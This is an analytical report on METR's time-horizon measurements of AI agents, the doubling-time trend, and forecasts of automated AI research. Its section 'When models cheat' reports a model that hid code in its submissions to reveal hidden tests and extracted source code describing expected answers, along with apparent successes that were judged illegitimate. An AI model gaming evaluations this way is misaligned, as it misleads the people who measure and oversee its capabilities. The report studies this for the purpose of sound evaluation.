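On the original tasks, GPT-2 had a time horizon of about 2 seconds. By March 2025, the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about 50 minutes. The later version of their paper added OpenAI's o3, released that April, at 110 minutes.

Between GPT-2 and o3, the time horizon doubled almost 12 times in a little over six years, or about once every six months. METR's official estimate is slightly slower because it uses every leading model instead of only the first and last. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon, plotted against the date the developer announced the model. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, and o3 lies clearly above it. METR also tested a straight-line increase in hours and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Both fitted the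 data up to March 2025 much worse than steady doubling did.

To estimate how much chance could have affected the result, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of their own task families, tasks and attempts. The middle 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain. If a sample contained unusually easy tasks, every model's time horizon rose together, which moved the whole trend line but hardly changed its slope. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found the doubling time much more dependable than the time horizons.

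Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, to see how the failures had changed. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, but o1 did so in only 2. Giving up too early became the most common problem, rising from 8 cases to 16. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed at harder tasks, and the samples are small. But it fits the idea that a long task requires an agent to notice its mistakes and recover from them, since even an agent that is good at the individual steps will eventually make a mistake.

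### The January 2026 tasks

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks, and METR had few long ones left to test them with. In January 2026, METR released a new version of the task set with 228 tasks. It added 73 from HCAST that had not been ready for the original paper, removed 15, and changed the wording or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

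METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. The move showed that a time horizon partly depends on the setup. On the old tasks, o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of that could be chance, and METR found that the new tasks mattered more than the new software. Together, the changes had the following effects:

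| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | January 2026 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older models' time horizons went down and the newer models' went up, so the trend line got steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. None of the models had changed, but METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, because it never had a strict rule for deciding which tasks to include.

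METR did not retest the models from before 2023, some of which were no longer available. When it combined their old results with the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months. The four-month doubling time is for models since 2023, although Newsroom America and Faisal both say that the original chart showed this rate. For models since 2024, the January tasks gave an even shorter doubling time of 89 days.

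Adding more long tasks also made the estimates for the best models less uncertain. On the original tasks, the upper end of the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, more than four times the central estimate. On the new set, it was about 12 hours. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates of how long the other 26 would take them.

### Running out of long tasks

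In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them.

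Saturation makes a time horizon hard to estimate because the curve needs results on both sides of the point where it crosses 50%. If an agent succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures, so the estimate depends on a small number of long tasks. Changing the result on one or two of them can move it by many hours. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to how it is calculated. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

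On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A model at that level could be well ahead of its predecessors, but METR could no longer reliably measure by how much.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier sets. The longest of the original tasks took about 30 hours, so they could not have shown whether an agent's time horizon had reached a working week.

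The update also added more open-ended work, including tasks that depend on judgment. Models did much worse on these tasks. METR had mainly charted software tasks before, and the additions made its work a broader study of whether AI could speed up AI research.

The time horizon kept growing exponentially. Faisal, citing reporting by *The Information*, writes that it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Of the published doubling times, seven months corresponds to about 3.3-fold growth in a year, 4.3 months to about 7-fold, and 3.6 months to about 10-fold.

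The two new figures are consistent with the earlier results. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, eleven months before the update, so the time horizon doubled about every 3.8 months. The check is rough because the two time horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the January update showed that new tasks alone can change the apparent rate.

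The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, as they already were for the longest tasks in January, because timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Five successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take 200 hours of skilled work, and METR might have to pay for about twice that if people failed as often as they did on the original HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A whole set of such tasks would soon cost more than all the human testing in the 2025 paper. A time horizon of "about a week" therefore refers largely to tasks that METR expects to take a person a week, whereas the 50 minutes it reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rested mostly on tasks that people had completed while being timed.

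## Turning task length into a forecast of automated AI research

If the best agents can complete tasks that take people about a week, and that length doubles every few months, we can calculate when agents will be able to complete tasks as long as a research project. That date matters for an intelligence explosion only if agents that can finish tasks of that length can also do AI research.

### The case for the proxy

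David Rein of METR said on the AXRP podcast that METR worries most about a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems can do most of the research themselves. METR measures time horizons partly to find out how close agents are to that point, and its software and machine learning tasks resemble much of that research.

Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work those companies know best.

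Measuring time horizons in working hours is also convenient because they can be compared directly with the time estimates in a project plan. Rein's rough threshold for concern was 40 hours. He thought a company could then plausibly delegate weeks of work to AI systems, which might speed up AI progress "quite a bit".

Ordinary benchmarks have no common unit of difficulty. Models do badly on a new benchmark, improve for a year or two and approach 100%, and then researchers need a harder one with a different scale. Before METR's paper, anyone describing the progress between 2017 and 2025 could say only that models had moved from easy benchmarks to hard ones. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets researchers plot questions that take seconds and programming jobs that take days on the same chart.

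Although the scale has no upper limit, any set of tasks has a longest one. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR can extend the chart without starting over, but it has to build longer tasks to do so.

The trend's regularity surprised Rein, who had expected progress to depend on accidents, such as which companies the head of the chipmaker Nvidia favored. He had doubted that plotting progress against calendar dates would show any pattern. He now thinks of the trend as something like an economic model, in which competing firms put growing amounts of money and compute into better systems. This explanation is also a reason for caution, because the trend could slow if the money or compute stopped growing as fast.

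So far, forecasts based on the trend have been too low. Rein said in September 2025 that a four-month doubling time would bring the best models to task lengths of 4 hours by the end of the year, 8 hours by spring and 16 hours by fall 2026. By November 2026, the best models had reached about 40 hours, more than one doubling above the forecast. Cotra also made predictions about software engineering on January 14, 2026, and a month later she considered them much too conservative.

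Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that if self-improvement requires five skills, an AI with four of them may be very far from an AI with all five. Rein called this a legitimate concern. He hoped that performance on a varied set of tasks would also reflect skills those tasks did not test, but METR had not checked this on a set of tasks chosen to be different. A regular trend is good evidence that the time horizon measures something real, but not that it covers every skill AI research needs.

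### From one week to six months

An extrapolation needs a current time horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current time horizon)

The forecast starts from a time horizon of 40 hours, the approximate figure for November 2026. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, about 4.2 times 40, so a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or 25 times 40, so a six-month horizon is 4.6 doublings away. The table uses the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run doubling time of seven months.

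| Target time horizon | Doublings needed | Months at the recent rate | Months at the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 months | 4.6 | 17 | 33 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 years | 7.2 | 26 | 51 |

The dates run from mid-2027 to early 2031. An error in the starting point changes them fairly little. If the best models' true time horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, every date would be later by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the recent rate.

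The choice of doubling time matters much more. The straightforward extrapolation in METR's 2025 paper put a one-month time horizon in 2030. Extrapolating at the recent rate moves that date to mid-2027. Chan and colleagues assumed a doubling time of about three months and tentatively projected that AI systems will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

The recent rate may not last. Some of the speed-up since 2024 may have come from developers devoting a rapidly growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep growing forever. On the other hand, the rate has already lasted longer than the first few data points gave reason to expect.

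The forecast also depends on the success rate chosen. In METR's 2025 data, 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If that ratio still holds, requiring 80% instead of 50% adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the recent rate. AI would then be able to do six-month tasks with 80% reliability in about two years.

Nobody has a good way to choose the target task length. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called 80% reliability on one-month tasks unlikely by the start of 2028, and said that full automation of AI research would probably not follow quickly even if models got there. If the recent trend continues, models will reach that level around spring 2028, so the first judgment now looks less safe. Extrapolating the trend can't test the second, which depends on how useful a month-long time horizon would be for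 automating AI research.

Longer targets are also poorly defined. METR's tasks are self-contained, but people usually collaborate on projects that last months. Could an AI with a three-year time horizon replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could it do the whole job without any feedback? METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

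### Why the doublings might get shorter

An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so for such an AI to exist by some date, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Each doubling of task length may require fewer new abilities than the last. An agent that can plan, keep records and recover from mistakes well enough for a one-year project may need to learn little more for a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may have required several new skills. Doublings could also get harder for a while, if long projects depend on things that are hard to train, such as learning on the job.

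A small change in the doubling time has little effect at first and a very large effect later. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more:

| Change in each doubling | Months to a 6-month horizon | Months to a 3-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 14 | 19 | 36 |
| None | 17 | 26 | Never |
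| 10% longer | 20 | 36 | Never |

If automating AI research takes a six-month time horizon, the dates forecast under the three assumptions differ by only half a year. If it takes a three-year time horizon, they differ by almost a year and a half. If it takes an AI that never fails because of a task's length, only one of the assumptions gives a date.

The data are not yet enough to tell which assumption is right. In 2025 Rein guessed, with low confidence, that growth was still exponential but at a faster rate than before 2024. He called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to parts of a series with 10 or 15 points. The estimated doubling time later fell from 4.3 months to 3.6, which might be real acceleration, but METR had also changed the tasks.

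Even a clear upward bend in the time horizon trend would be ambiguous. It could come from AI systems helping with research, which is what people worried about an explosion are looking for. But the time horizon would also rise sharply if developers supplied the last few missing abilities at an ordinary pace, because the measure goes to infinity when the last obstacle disappears.

### A scenario and a model

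The best-known forecast to draw on METR's trend is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop through 2027, based on trend extrapolations, war games and expert advice. One of the forecasts behind it extended the time-horizon trend until an AI could outperform the best human programmers. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

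The year in the title *AI 2027* was the one its authors considered most likely, though many readers took it as the date they expected. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. A median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by a member of the team, gave 2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the essay suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

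People can check a detailed scenario against events as they happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also built the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, a forecaster chose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converted it into a level of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. The model then simulated how quickly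 developers would reach that level, accounting for AI speeding up the work along the way.

This feedback is the main thing the model adds to a straight extrapolation, but forecasters must still guess what time horizon an automated coder would need. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from an 80% time horizon of three years to one of one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by more than six months. He and his colleague Eli Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Together with smaller changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

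The model also depends heavily on the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Nobody has measured it, so the forecast mostly reflects its author's opinion about the parameter's value.

### Replacing task length with uplift

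The forecasters reached a similar conclusion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the target. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

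In the simple version of the uplift method, the gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimates as an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

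This target is much less uncertain. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. But today's uplift is hard to establish. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. The same calculation gives 44 months if uplift starts at 1.04 and 13 months if it starts at 4. Time horizons have the opposite weakness, since METR can measure today's value fairly well but nobody knows what value to use as the target.

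Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the same person chose the inputs for all three. The update concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming what they already believed.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, left time horizons out of his forecast altogether. His model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. By Amdahl's law, automation makes the labor side of research 1/(1−*f*) times as productive. Kwa put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The factor would be 1.33 to 2 for that range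 and 100 for an *f* of 99%.

The share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it. Kwa assumed that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take AI from 50% of tasks to 73%. If that figure is 20-fold, near the middle of the range, effective compute must grow about a million-fold to go from 50% to 99%. Kwa started with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, for a combined rate of 13-fold. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes about five and a half years.

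The full simulation also lets automation speed up the research and assumes that growth in compute slows after 2029. Its median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032. Kwa made several assumptions intended to be conservative: AI never automates the last few tasks, superior AI judgment about what to research adds no extra benefit, and progress on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. Most simulations still had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

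The model is useful because it shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. But Kwa describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses". He spent about 15 hours on the project and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. He also doubts that anyone could test the model against past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025. A commenter on *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the range much.

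### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

The largest revision came on November 10. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the difference. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

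All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI. That is a higher bar than the automated coder, so the change since the summer is larger than the dates alone suggest:

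| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| About January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| February 2026 | Kwa | Over 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
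| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their forecast. When they kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and its staff's own reports of labor uplift gave mid-2028. None of the simple extrapolations used time horizons, and METR's new task-length results did not appear until ten days later.

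The dates agree fairly well, but the evidence behind them is not independent. Nearly all of it concerns one company, and much of it comes from that company's staff. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Lifland and colleagues also could not determine why their model had missed what happened, which is a reason to put less trust in the corrected version's median of February 2027.

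They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that companies will automate that research, but argue that the next step will be slow because AI systems will need data from other fields. Faster progress at Anthropic is not evidence against this view. The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical still. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) questions whether recursive self-improvement will lead to a sudden takeoff.

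## Checking whether the measurement is sound

A forecast based on task length needs two measurements: the length of the tasks the best models can complete now (the level) and how fast that length is growing (the slope). An error in the level is much less serious than an error in the slope, because it moves all the forecast dates by the same amount, while an error in the slope moves later dates more.

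### A few tasks decide the result

METR gives a 95% range for every time horizon. The range shows how much the estimate moves when METR redraws tasks at random from its own set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 3.9 |
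| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 11.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | 6.5 |

Nobody can rank the first four models from these numbers. The range for Opus 4.5 was even wider on the original tasks. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable, but Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

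The ranges are widest at the top because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In March, METR (2026) tested how much a few tasks could matter by leaving out the 34 whose instructions and solutions are public. Most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts at each of four of them, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded in more than half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. The successes were probably genuine, but the measure isn't precise if a few problems can change it by almost five hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either.

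The choice of curve also affects the time horizon, sometimes in odd ways. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve implies almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve fall more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried about ten alternatives to its standard curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%, mostly within the ranges METR had already given.

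The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November help with the shortage of long tasks, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates.

### How wrong the human times could be

METR calculates its ranges as if it knew exactly how long each task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian point out that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The share is higher among longer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only 96 of the 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench have lengths based on timing people, while the other 41% have estimated lengths. A task counts as timed even if only one person finished it.

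In its March study, METR compared repeated timings of the same task and found that about 80% fell within a factor of 3 of the task's likely true length. About 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of 4. Averaging three successful timings reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.8.

These errors can also bias the result. Many of the longest recorded times will be too long by chance, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra random error to the human times, measuring how much the time horizon rose, and extrapolating backward to zero error. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR puts little weight on that number and couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. When it instead treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' time horizons fell by only 10%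 to 15%.

Leaving out people's failures, by contrast, lowers the measured task lengths. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after eight. METR records four hours, although the third person would have needed more than eight. Kwa defends this in his note for METR by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. He agrees that treating failures as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths.

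ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026 estimates the size of these effects. Counting failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the random uncertainty in human times makes the models' ranges 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

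The doubling time is so stable because it depends only on the ratios between models' time horizons. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every model's time horizon would double, but the number of doublings between GPT-2 and the latest model would stay the same. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 equals only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the recent rate and eight at the long-run rate.

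### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this defense fails because the errors are probably not the same for every task. He starts with how METR recruited and paid the people it timed. METR found its HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful timings per task, often from the same people. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more. Bonuses for success and speed could add $25 to $150 an hour, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus.

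METR's observations also suggest that the times are too long. It watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They spent over a quarter of their time on METR's tasks looking up things they had forgotten. Witkin also points out that METR's maintainers fixed its software much faster than contractors did. He concludes that a model with a five-hour time horizon might be doing what a suitable expert could do in one hour.

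If the recorded human times are too long, the error may affect the time horizon's growth rate as well as its level, and the growth rate matters more. Specialists couldn't do a task of a few seconds much faster, but they might finish a supposedly long one in a fraction of the recorded time. If so, METR overstates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and the true time horizon has grown more slowly than the chart suggests. METR's uncertainty ranges don't cover this possibility, because METR resamples the tasks but keeps each task's human time fixed.

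ErnestScribbler's result does not fully answer the objection, because it deals with random uncertainty rather than an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which would be an error of this kind and could change the doubling time, and asks METR for the data to test this. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and growth would look slower than it was, which would work against Witkin's conclusion.

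A few hypothetical errors show how much is at stake. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about 2 seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, and Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours:

| Error in the human times | Doublings from 2 seconds to 16 hours | Doublings from 1 hour to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 4 |
| All tasks really take half as long | 14.8 | 4 |
| Only the 16-hour tasks take half as long | 13.8 | 3 |
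| 16-hour tasks take a tenth as long, 1-hour tasks a fifth | 11.5 | 3 |

Even the last case would lengthen the doubling time since 2019 by only 29%, from about seven months to nine. The recent trend is more sensitive to such changes because it covers fewer doublings. Task length rose from one hour to 16 in about 14 months, which is four doublings at 3.5 months each. If there were only three doublings in that time, each would have taken 4.7 months.

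Kwa draws the same distinction in his note for METR. The tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would not change the long-run doubling time much. But most of the longer tasks have no timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

Witkin goes further and says that no meaningful conclusions can be drawn from the benchmark. That is too strong, because his objections would not account for all of the steady growth over six years, though they are good reasons to doubt a doubling time of three or four months. He is also right to distrust the common defense that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a reply to readers at Transformer, he noted that many of those benchmarks rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models heavily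 for all of them.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by applying item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized exams, to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability from which systems solved which tasks. They then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

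Difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by predicting results for groups of tasks they had held back, and it did better than the standard approach on all 12 measures they used.

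Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two approaches give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian accept that time horizons have grown exponentially, so their finding affects how to interpret the growth more than whether it happened.

The flat stretch could still have made progress look faster than it was. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, already inside the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the end of it by February 2025. The climb from 4 to 30 minutes is almost three doublings. But growth stayed fast above the flat stretch. The time horizon went from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is 2.3 doublings in nine months, or one about every four months.

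The bigger problem for forecasts is that nobody knows what the scale looks like above 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch between a week and six months, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one that would take them years. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a related problem with the trend line. Four reasonable curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

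Gregory Lewis goes further and argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units. A test can show that one system is better than another, but the gap in scores need not match the gap in ability. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose time horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of ability, that upgrade would have added more ability than all previous progress in AI.

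Counting doublings instead makes the upgrade look like an ordinary step. Lewis thinks this may be closer to the truth, because the time people need seems to rise exponentially with the difficulty of a task. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons. He also suspects that some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the way METR combined its very short tasks with the longer ones. The longer tasks may separate strong and weak models more sharply, so the same gain in ability would raise the time horizon more.

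Lewis's argument has little effect on a forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks, since that only requires the trend to continue, whatever its units mean. But it weakens the inference from a steepening curve to an intelligence explosion. The curve could steepen because models are improving faster, or because they have reached a part of the scale where the same improvement produces a larger increase in task length.

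### When models cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

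| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than 16 months of progress at the recent rate. None of the rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the time horizon too short. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR needed most.

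METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but the trend is supposed to come from measurements of individual models. If METR has to use the trend to decide which measurement is plausible, the chart can no longer show when a model departs from the trend.

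GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. According to Metavert, METR reviewed attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Flawed tasks are partly the cause. In January, METR (2026) removed or changed many of the original tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily exploit a loophole.

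METR can correct only for cheating that its staff find. Undetected cheating makes the measured time horizons too long, and if cheating by newer models is harder to detect, the trend will be too steep as well.

### When developers train on similar tasks

Nearly all of METR's original tasks are scored by software, and developers can use any task of that kind for reinforcement learning. So, as Kwa explains in his note for METR, a test has to be more realistic than the tasks companies train on if it is not to overstate real-world performance. That is hard for a nonprofit, because the companies spend far more on such tasks than it can.

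Leaked answers are a smaller part of this problem. Witkin notes that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. But most models did about as well when METR removed the public tasks from its calculations. Keeping tasks private reduces memorization, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar problems.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes the result as a general benchmark bias. A problem is easy to put in a benchmark when someone already knows exactly what counts as a solution. Such problems are usually easier than ones where nobody knows, and developers can train their models on them best. Benchmark scores would then overstate what AI can do on other problems. Kwa mentions that METR may also introduce bias by mostly building tasks that current models can't do but may be able to do in a year or two.

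No one has measured how much of the growth in time horizons comes from this kind of training. Reanalyzing METR's existing data can't show it, because a model that has practiced on similar tasks really does succeed at the test tasks, even if its improvement is narrow. If developers keep increasing this training, the time horizon could keep doubling at the same rate while broader research ability grows much more slowly. This is a more serious problem for the measured growth rate than slow testers or unfinished attempts, which tend to affect all models alike.

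### The slope is sturdier than the level

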